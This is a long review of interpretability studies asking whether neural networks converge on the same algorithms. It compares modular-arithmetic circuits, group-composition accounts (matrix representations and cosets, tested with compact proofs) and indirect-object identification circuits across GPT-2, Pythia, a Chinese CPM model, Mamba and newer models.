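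Choosing a good description can lead to a discovery. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks use all frequencies, which suggested a different algorithm from the one used for addition. Nguyen relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to produce it. Multiplying two numbers means adding these powers, just as 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. Before the relabelling, none of the 512 MLP neurons had a single clear frequency. Afterwards 496 did, and the network turned out to use only four main frequencies. About 80% of the seeds produced this mechanism. An arbitrary relabelling would not reveal such a simple pattern, so the similarity to addition is real, even though it is visible only with the right labels.

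Whether a disc and a torus count as different algorithms depends on what we want to predict. In both, each neuron responds to waves in a and b and raises the logits near the sum of its preferred values. But only with the disc should we expect errors when the points for a and b cancel. On the torus, if the neurons' preferences cover all combinations evenly, the signal is equally strong for every pair, because changing a or b only changes which neurons respond. The side-by-side MLP can therefore produce the Clock's logits without multiplying its inputs, and the 2023 measures place it at the Clock's end of the scale. For predicting errors, it is useful to distinguish networks that add the number vectors early from those that keep them apart.

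Networks with learnable attention are harder to classify. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model B, their main example of a Clock, it did not fail at particular differences. This is hard to reconcile with a pure disc, though the neurons with waves in a + b may explain it. The unifying arguments also assume wave-like neurons, so it is unclear how well they apply to the networks in the 2023 study that arranged the numbers along a line.

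Other researchers have not fully adopted the single-algorithm view. In October 2026, Riemenschneider and Frank still called the Clock the canonical solution and noted that other set-ups may produce other algorithms. Nguyen cites both accounts without choosing between them.

Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained language model, is a clearer example of a network that uses a different algorithm. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains how the model works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. A Clock or Pizza network for months would wrap around at 12 during the addition.

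To add numbers, Llama uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. This is closer to the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem than anything in the small networks with prime moduli, although the theorem uses periods that share no factors. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) attributes the step to 28 neurons. The researchers could change the month Llama named by changing the sum on these circles, but only after amplifying the circles to many times their normal size. They studied only this model and have not worked out how it turns 14 into February.

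## Do networks solve every finite group in the same way?

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, in which a network learns to predict the result of combining any two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another member of the set, and every operation has an opposite that undoes it. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition, and the ways to shuffle five cards form another group.

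Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks use the same algorithm for every finite group. A second team then trained networks of the same design on the same task and reported finding a different algorithm.

### The symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, or movements after which it looks the same. You can leave it alone, rotate it by 120° or 240°, or flip it across one of three axes. When you combine two of these movements, their order can matter. If you rotate the triangle 120° anticlockwise and then flip it left to right, the lower left corner ends up where it started. If you flip first and then rotate, the lower right corner does instead.

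Each symmetry rearranges the three corners, so this group is the same as S3, the group of permutations of three items. Most of the research uses S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items.

A representation gives each element of a group a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. For the triangle, these can be 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange three coordinates, one for each corner. Rearranging the coordinates never changes their sum, so we can set this constant part aside and use 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect the plane. These can't be split any further, which makes them an irreducible representation, or irrep. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same group as an example and lists two more irreps, which assign each element a single number instead of a larger matrix. The trivial irrep assigns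 1 to every element, and the sign irrep assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to flips.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In the 2 × 2 irrep, the trace is 2 for leaving the triangle alone, −1 for each of the two rotations and 0 for each of the three flips. In every irrep, no element has a larger trace than the one that changes nothing.

### Multiplying matrices

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, "group composition via representations", uses this fact. To combine a and b, the network:

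1. looks up the matrices for a and b
2. multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined element ab
3. multiplies the result by the matrix for the opposite of each candidate answer c, and uses the trace as the logit for c

If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab, so the trace is as large as possible. For the triangle, the right answer gets a logit of 2 and the others get 0 or −1. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irrep and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm. A network can run the algorithm with several irreps at once and add the logits.

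The team's main example was an MLP with 128 neurons that had learned S5. It used two of the seven irreps: the sign irrep and the "standard" irrep of 4 × 4 matrices. The weights for the input elements used only 17 of the 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the neurons, 119 handled the standard irrep, 7 handled the sign irrep and 2 never responded.

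The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only this part reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that varied with the standard matrix for ab, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing (4.79). Removing the parts that varied with the separate matrices for a and b had no effect.

The evidence for step 2 was weaker. The product matrix accounted for only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons, compared with 77% for the two separate input matrices. The researchers worked out how neurons could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional irreps, where the matrices are single numbers.

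On this account, the network memorises a matrix for each element, so it shouldn't be able to handle an element missing from the training data. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested this with MLPs and transformers in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* They withheld some elements from training, then had the networks combine each one with the identity element, which leaves every element unchanged. The correct answer is always the withheld element, but no network reliably gave it.

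### One family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six items, and the even permutations of five items. They trained MLPs and transformers on each group, using four seeds per architecture, for a total of 56 networks. For every group and architecture, the irreps a network used explained an average of at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights.

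The algorithm did not fully explain every network. In the transformers that added modulo 118, the average loss rose from almost zero to 0.25 when only the terms that the algorithm predicts were kept. These networks must have been using something that the algorithm leaves out.

The irreps a network learned varied with the seed. Across 50 MLPs trained on S5, the sign and standard irreps were the most common. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more, and transformers consistently used fewer than MLPs. Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of dimension. In one run, the network learned two irreps at different times, and its performance on unseen pairs improved in two jumps.

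The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The weak form is fairly precise here, because mathematicians can list a group's irreps before anyone trains a network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds some theoretical support, proving that in an idealised two-layer network, each neuron almost always converges to a single irrep, whatever the group.

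Architecture may matter more when a network has to combine a long sequence of elements. Marchetti and colleagues showed that a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also constructed recurrent networks that combine the elements one at a time, and deeper networks that combine neighbouring pairs in parallel. A recurrent network and a deeper one could use all the same irreps and still compute different intermediate results.

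### Cosets in the same kind of network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this set-up for S5 and S6. They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S5, the 24 shuffles that don't move the fifth card form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same extra shuffle gives a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to second place.

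Suppose a network has to combine two shuffles of five cards. One neuron might detect whether together they move the card from place 5 to place 1. Its input is the sum of two numbers, which depend on the place where the card is between the shuffles:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

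If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. The sum is zero only when the two places match, so any other value means the card does not end up in place 1. When the sum is positive, the neuron raises the logits of all shuffles that don't move the card from place 5 to place 1. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums too, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those.

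Together, the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place identify every permutation. The network therefore works by elimination, and this description involves no matrix multiplication. The networks also used other subgroups, and each network had at least two neurons that tracked whether the combined permutation was even or odd.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S5 or all 1,455 subgroups of S6 for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's values. In the vast majority of neurons, almost none of the variation in these values was within cosets.

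The researchers then removed the neurons that fitted worst. With the loosest threshold, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept their accuracy, but this test is weak because it removed only about one neuron per network. A stricter threshold removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy.

The coset account also explains why the logits look like traces. The trace of a shuffle's standard matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix account predicts that the logit for c is the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. In the coset account, the network counts the cosets that ab and c share, which for these subgroups gives the same number without 1 subtracted. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the answer, so it is hard to tell the two accounts apart from the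 logits.

Stander and colleagues had other reasons to reject the matrix account. They found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81%, while those of neurons that shared only the type of subgroup had a correlation of about zero. The circuit for one type of subgroup also used one irrep in some runs and a different irrep in others. Under the matrix account, these would be two circuits, although they behave in the same way.

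### What the causal tests showed

To test their account, Stander and colleagues changed the S5 networks in ways whose effects they could predict. For example, reversing the sign of one of the neurons' two inputs should ruin performance, because matching places would no longer cancel, but reversing both should do no harm. Noise that pushes the inputs up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because it activates neurons that should be off. All these predictions were correct.

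They were also correct for a network that can't be using exact cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on addition modulo 53, a group with no useful cosets because 53 is prime. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs for each group.

| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
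| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value greatly reduced the loss on S5, which had seemed especially strong evidence for the coset explanation, but it also reduced the loss on modular addition. Wu and colleagues explain that ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and that the s/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |s| alone therefore roughly doubles the useful signal.

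The tests could have refuted the coset account but didn't, so they are some evidence for it. They don't show that the networks run this algorithm rather than another one with the same symmetries. McCracken and colleagues might object that addition networks do use cosets, if approximate ones count, and they see this as a link between cyclic and permutation groups. But if approximate cosets count, the tests support a much broader claim than the one Stander and colleagues made.

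### How an irrep permutes a set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found structure that fits both accounts. The networks they could explain used a finite set of vectors for each irrep, and multiplying any vector in the set by any of the irrep's matrices gave a vector in the same set. For the standard irrep of S5, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on other groups, the vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron or an icosahedron.

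The triangle group shows how this works. Its set consists of three vectors, from the centre of the triangle to each corner. Suppose that, measured along some direction, the corners have the coordinates 1, 0 and −1. The network needs one neuron for each ordered pair of corners, including pairs of a corner with itself, so nine in all. For the pair (P, Q), the neuron's input is:

coordinate of the corner that the second operation moves to Q − coordinate of the corner to which the first operation moves P

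The neuron's input is zero if the two operations together move P to Q, as in the card example. If the input is positive, the neuron lowers the logits of all operations that move P to Q by that amount and raises the others by half as much. No neuron lowers the correct answer's logit, because the ones that could are off.

Adding up the nine neurons gives each candidate a logit that depends only on how it differs from the right answer:

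| Difference from the right answer | Logit from the trace | Logit from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| A rotation | −1 | −1 |
| A flip that swaps the corners at 1 and 0, or at 0 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A flip that swaps the corners at 1 and −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both methods choose the right answer, but their logits differ. In this example, the trace explains 80% of the variance in the neurons' logits. A similar difference may be why the traces explained only 84.8% of the logit variance in the original S5 network.

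The circuit also explains what each team saw in single neurons. A neuron's input from one operation can take only as many values as there are vectors, and each value corresponds to a coset. The same input is also a weighted sum of the entries in an irrep's matrix. Wu and colleagues proved that input weights have both properties only if they come from such a set of vectors. The earlier accounts did not describe how the neurons fit together. All the neurons for a set measure along the same direction, and every pair of vectors has a neuron.

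This may explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so a larger set requires more neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had expected lower-dimensional irreps to be more common, and were surprised that networks preferred the standard irrep to the sign-standard irrep, which is also four-dimensional.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons for a complete circuit | Frequency in 50 networks |
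|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 (a simpler circuit) | among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | among the two most common |
| Five-dimensional, smaller set | 5 | 6 | 36 | less common |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| Five-dimensional, larger set | 5 | 12 | 144 | less common |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

Wu and colleagues report that the irreps' order by set size matches their order by frequency. The match is most convincing at the two ends, because the three irreps in the middle were about equally common. A network with 128 neurons is too small for the six-dimensional irrep, which needs 400. It is also too small for the larger five-dimensional circuit, which needs 144, so networks that learned that circuit probably had an incomplete version. These results don't predict what a particular seed will produce, and Levine (2026), in *Math for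 AI Safety*, still lists the question of which irreps training selects as an open problem.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input.

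Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attended most to the largest number and copied it, and their average accuracy across 151 seeds was 99.92%. Running one network on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof based on part of this explanation took only about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. An even shorter proof guaranteed only 70%. Shorter proofs often guarantee less because they have to assume that any unexplained irregularities in the weights combine in the worst possible way.

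For S5, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others. The idealised network has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

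A wrong explanation makes the limit so large that the proof guarantees little or nothing. It can't lead to a false guarantee, because step 3 uses the real network's weights.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks with different seeds. Checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and confirmed that the networks were almost perfect. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. These times don't include the work of finding each network's irreps and vectors. The difference matters more for larger groups, because the computation needed to check every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the computation for the proof grows only with its square.

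The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. A proof based on cosets could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. The coset account may still be correct, and the researchers say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. But the account allows many sets of values that cancel for matching places, including some that also nearly cancel for places that don't match, which would make the network unreliable. It also specifies little about the output weights.

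### The networks that did not fit

In 45 of the 100 networks, the explanation failed in one of two ways. In some, the neurons for an irrep didn't all measure along the same direction. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably stopped at a poorer solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues found in modular addition. Ten other networks fit the explanation but also lacked a 95% guarantee, because the proof was too loose.

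In all 100 networks, single neurons had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported. The networks differed in how their neurons fitted together, which neither team had fully described. The explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on S4, the permutations of four items, and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five items. Missing pairs were more common in groups that, relative to their size, need large sets of vectors.

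Whether networks solve every finite group in the same way depends on how much detail we include. For all the groups tested, networks build their neurons from irreps. For permutation groups, researchers can precisely describe how about half of the networks combine these neurons. Nobody has shown whether the rest run a rougher version of the same algorithm or a different one.

Compact proofs can help answer such questions, but so far only in tiny networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using these proofs on larger models is that researchers have had to write them by hand.

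### Different networks or different interpreters?

Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same group, but the first team reported that the network multiplies matrices and the second that it eliminates cosets. A difference in architecture therefore can't explain their different conclusions. If the first team had studied only MLPs and the second only transformers, readers would probably have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the algorithm depends on the architecture.

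The two teams disagree partly because they used different methods. Chughtai and colleagues looked for activity that varies with the product matrix. A coset neuron's activity also varies with it, because one entry in a permutation matrix records whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. Stander and colleagues looked at the values of individual neurons, where cosets are easy to see but a matrix spread over many neurons is not. Both teams found real structure, and each described an algorithm that would produce what it found.

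A claim that two networks run different algorithms is therefore much stronger if researchers have applied the same method to both. It also helps to check whether the two descriptions predict different results, as the trace and the nine neurons do for the triangle.

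## Do language models of different sizes and families identify the indirect object in the same way?

In indirect-object identification (IOI), a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Several teams have applied nearly the same method to different language models, so their results are easier to compare than those on finite groups, where methods differed more. Researchers usually compare other models with GPT-2 small, whose IOI circuit was the first to be worked out in detail.

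### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A simple algorithm for identifying the indirect object is to find all the names, rule out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together do roughly this. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits of the two names, and then to trace what those heads depend on.

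| Class of head | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | records where "John" appeared before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | also points to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
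| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | varies | copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject", the name that appears twice. These heads change the name movers' queries by passing on information about which name is repeated and where it first appeared.

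Position mattered more than the name itself. When the researchers changed only the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The circuit therefore rules out the wrong name more by its place in the sentence than by the word "John" itself.

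The three name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

GPT-2 small also has two negative name movers, which work like the name movers but with the sign reversed, so they push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and lowers its loss when it is wrong. The eight backup heads kept GPT-2 small working without its name movers, but only four of them closely resemble name movers when the model runs normally. The researchers suspect that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

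With the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, the 26 heads kept 87% of the lead. But the account is incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two leads differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original lead of 3.56. Another model could match the known circuit and still differ from GPT-2 small in the parts of the computation that the circuit leaves out.

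The account did make one correct prediction: if the circuit works by detecting repetition, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect.

### The same steps in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, twice as many as GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium and found every type of component that Wang and colleagues had described, in the same order. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13 (counting from 0), and the main name movers are in layers 14 to 19. In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the main name movers are in layers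 9 and 10.

The main difference is in the negative name mover. GPT-2 medium has one important head of this type, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". This head contributed more to the right name's lead than any other head. Its queries depend on a mostly different set of heads from those that steer the name movers. GPT-2 medium can therefore lower the logit of the repeated name directly, as well as steer the name movers away from it.

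The 78% overlap often associated with the study is between two tasks within GPT-2 medium, not between two models. One task is IOI. In the other, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 were important for both. By comparison, only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium used to choose a number larger than a given one were also in its IOI circuit.

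The colour task was also a good test of the inhibition step. GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colours right, and its inhibition heads didn't single out the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and it rose to 93.7% when they did the same with the negative head as well. The name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts. This is strong evidence that the inhibition heads steer the name movers in GPT-2 medium, because the researchers used the account to change the model's behaviour on a task the account was not designed to explain.

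### Pythia across sizes and training

GPT-2 small and medium come from the same developer and have nearly the same design. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied a separate family, Pythia, whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. The team tested the behaviour of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Besides IOI, they used three tasks:

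- **Gendered pronouns:** continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"
- **Greater-than:** continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- **Subject-verb agreement:** continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is"

The researchers used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if they corrupted a connection, because testing every connection in every checkpoint would have taken too long. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

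All the models except the smallest reached about the same performance on each task, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. The heads also appeared at similar times. Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size, just before or as the models learned IOI. Successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" and support the greater-than task, appeared at about the same time as induction heads.

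To find out whether the models use the same steps for IOI, Tigges and colleagues calculated a share for each step:

share = effect of the heads with the expected role ÷ effect of all heads that could influence that step

| Step | Heads with the expected role | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the names' logits | name movers and copy-suppression heads | above 70% |
| Steering the name movers | S-inhibition heads | generally above 50% |
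| Informing the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads | generally above 50% |

These figures cover the four models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, since the 70-million-weight model never learned the task. Once a circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady for the rest of training. The second step gives the most specific support for a common algorithm, because a head counted as an S-inhibition head only if a test showed that its position information steers the name movers away from "John". The evidence for the third step is weaker, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could qualify, although the researchers also checked these heads by hand. Since the shares are only 50 to 70%, other mechanisms may also be involved.

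Meanwhile, individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. At the end of training, head 6 was one of the circuit's induction heads. The main head that replaced it as a name mover also lost that role late in training, just as another head gained it. Two checkpoints of the same network can therefore run the same algorithm with different heads. For IOI, we should expect at least as much variation between networks trained from different seeds.

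The researchers did this step-by-step analysis only for IOI. For the other tasks, they mainly tracked which components were in the circuit. Circuits in larger models tended to change less during training, but the gendered-pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably even near the end.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only five models. The researchers found that larger models have more heads in the same role, rather than more specialised ones.

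### Missing heads and reversed heads

Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, unlike the larger Pythia models. It relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. This changes the circuit more than the algorithm, because in GPT-2 small both kinds of head supply the position of the first "John".

Copy-suppression heads differ more between models. They lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 small, this hurts performance because the token is usually "Mary", the correct answer. In Pythia, both names already have high logits before these heads act. The heads help by lowering the logit of the name that appears more often, "John", which is the wrong answer.

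Model family does not fully explain this difference. GPT-2 medium's negative head also lowers the logit of "John", so on this point the model is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M has one copy-suppression head that helps with the task and another that hurts. When the researchers removed the name movers, Pythia-160M's harmful heads became less harmful, which partly made up for the loss.

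### Models trained on English and on Chinese

The models so far all learned mainly from English text, so their circuits might be particular to English. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of weights, a distilled version of CPM. They translated the names and sentence templates into Chinese and had native speakers check them. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.5% of the time, and CPM did so 84.5% of the time.

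Path patching revealed nearly the same circuit in CPM and GPT-2 small. CPM's duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads do the same jobs as those in GPT-2 small. But CPM has a copy-suppression head in place of negative name movers. This head gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name.

This is good evidence that training on different text, even in a different language, can lead to the same algorithm. The models had the same architecture, so the comparison doesn't test whether architecture affects the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also note that the circuit found by path patching depends heavily on which pairs of sentences researchers contrast.

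The team also tested a multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, in English and Chinese. How often each head was active on the English sentences correlated at 0.72 with how often it was active on the Chinese ones, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task. The heads had largely the same functions in both languages. But we might expect a single model to reuse its own heads, so the separately trained models are better evidence for universality.

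### A partial circuit in Mamba

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't have name movers or S-inhibition heads in the same sense. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a version with 370 million weights and 48 layers, which got about 96% of their sentences right. They focused on a harder form of the task with three names. For example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas".

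Layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers stopped every layer from moving information about the names between positions, then restored this ability one layer at a time, choosing the layer that helped most at each step. Layer 39 always came first, and layers 39 and 15 were in every set of layers that brought accuracy back to about 90%. Layer 0 also seemed important when they removed whole layers, but it appeared in only 18% of these sets, so it probably processes each word mostly at its own position.

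The convolution in layer 39 moves information about each name one position forward before the state stores it. Wang and colleagues found a matching off-by-one pattern in their study of induction in Mamba-130M. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also make the model output a different name by adjusting layer 39's activations with averages taken from other sentences. The adjustment had to be different for a name's first and second mentions.

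A model that represents first and second mentions differently has the information it needs to rule out repeated names. But the researchers did not work out how layer 39 uses this information, or whether any part of Mamba does the same job as the S-inhibition heads. We therefore know where Mamba brings the names together, but not yet which algorithm it uses to choose between them.

### OLMo, Qwen and Gemma

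Newer transformers seem to identify the indirect object in different ways. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, returned to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and concluded that a different type of head matters most for IOI in each. Xu chose heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and counted how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The table shows the change in this rate in percentage points. Where Xu also tested ten random sets of heads from the same layers as a control, their average change is in brackets.

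| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Five S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Previous-token heads matter most in Pythia 1B, S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B and name movers in OLMoE. These results show that the models depend on different heads, but they are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms. GPT-2 small would also seem not to need its name movers in a test like Xu's, because its backup heads would take over. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B. Removing its name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads did more damage than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and left the model slightly preferring the wrong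 name.

The small effect of removing induction heads is also hard to interpret, because Xu did not test duplicate-token heads, which can provide the same information. S-inhibition heads matter in OLMoE too if we measure logits instead of accuracy, since removing them reduced the right name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95. The three models therefore have more in common than we would conclude from the ranking of heads.

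Xu also reports that GPT-2 with 124 million weights can't do IOI, and that it gives the right name the higher probability only 57% of the time. But in earlier work, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both measured more than 99% for GPT-2 small, so Xu's figure probably reflects a difference in the model or the set-up.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion weights. Removing a single attention head eliminated at least 80% of the right name's lead in every Qwen model, while the Pythia models required removing two to five. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, but acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data.

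The comparison is uneven because six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen models, so removing one "head" disrupts all six or seven. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads are in the first layer. Removing the same shared set in Qwen2.5-1.5B also reduced its accuracy on factual questions to 1.7%. These heads probably do something that the model needs for almost any text, so the experiment is weak evidence about how Qwen identifies indirect objects.

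Gemma-3-4B seems to identify the indirect object using many attention heads that each contribute a little. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the strongest head for moving the name accounted for only 27% of the change in logits when the researchers swapped the names' roles. Three of the top ten heads didn't copy names at all by the usual measure. This could be the GPT-2 algorithm spread over more heads, or a different algorithm. The study used this task only as a comparison for another one and doesn't settle which.

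### Agreement at each level

The next table shows how the circuits compare where researchers have traced them step by step.

| Model | Detects the repeated name with | Steers attention away from it | Heads that lower a name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | duplicate-token and induction heads | yes | lower the right name |
| GPT-2 medium | duplicate-token and induction heads | yes | lower the wrong name |
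| Pythia-160M | induction heads | yes | some lower each name |
| Pythia-410M to 2.8B | duplicate-token and induction heads | yes | mainly lower the wrong name |
| CPM (Chinese) | duplicate-token and induction heads | yes | lower the wrong name |

All of these models share three algorithmic steps: they detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other name. At least some of these steps probably have to be handled by different attention heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a one-layer model with a single attention head gave each name in the prompt a probability of about 50%, because the head could copy names but couldn't also determine which one to copy.

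The steering step is more informative because a network could solve the task without it, by copying both names and then lowering the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small relies on steering alone, while GPT-2 medium, Pythia and CPM rely mainly on steering but also lower the repeated name's logit somewhat. The split is not by family, since it separates the two GPT-2 models.

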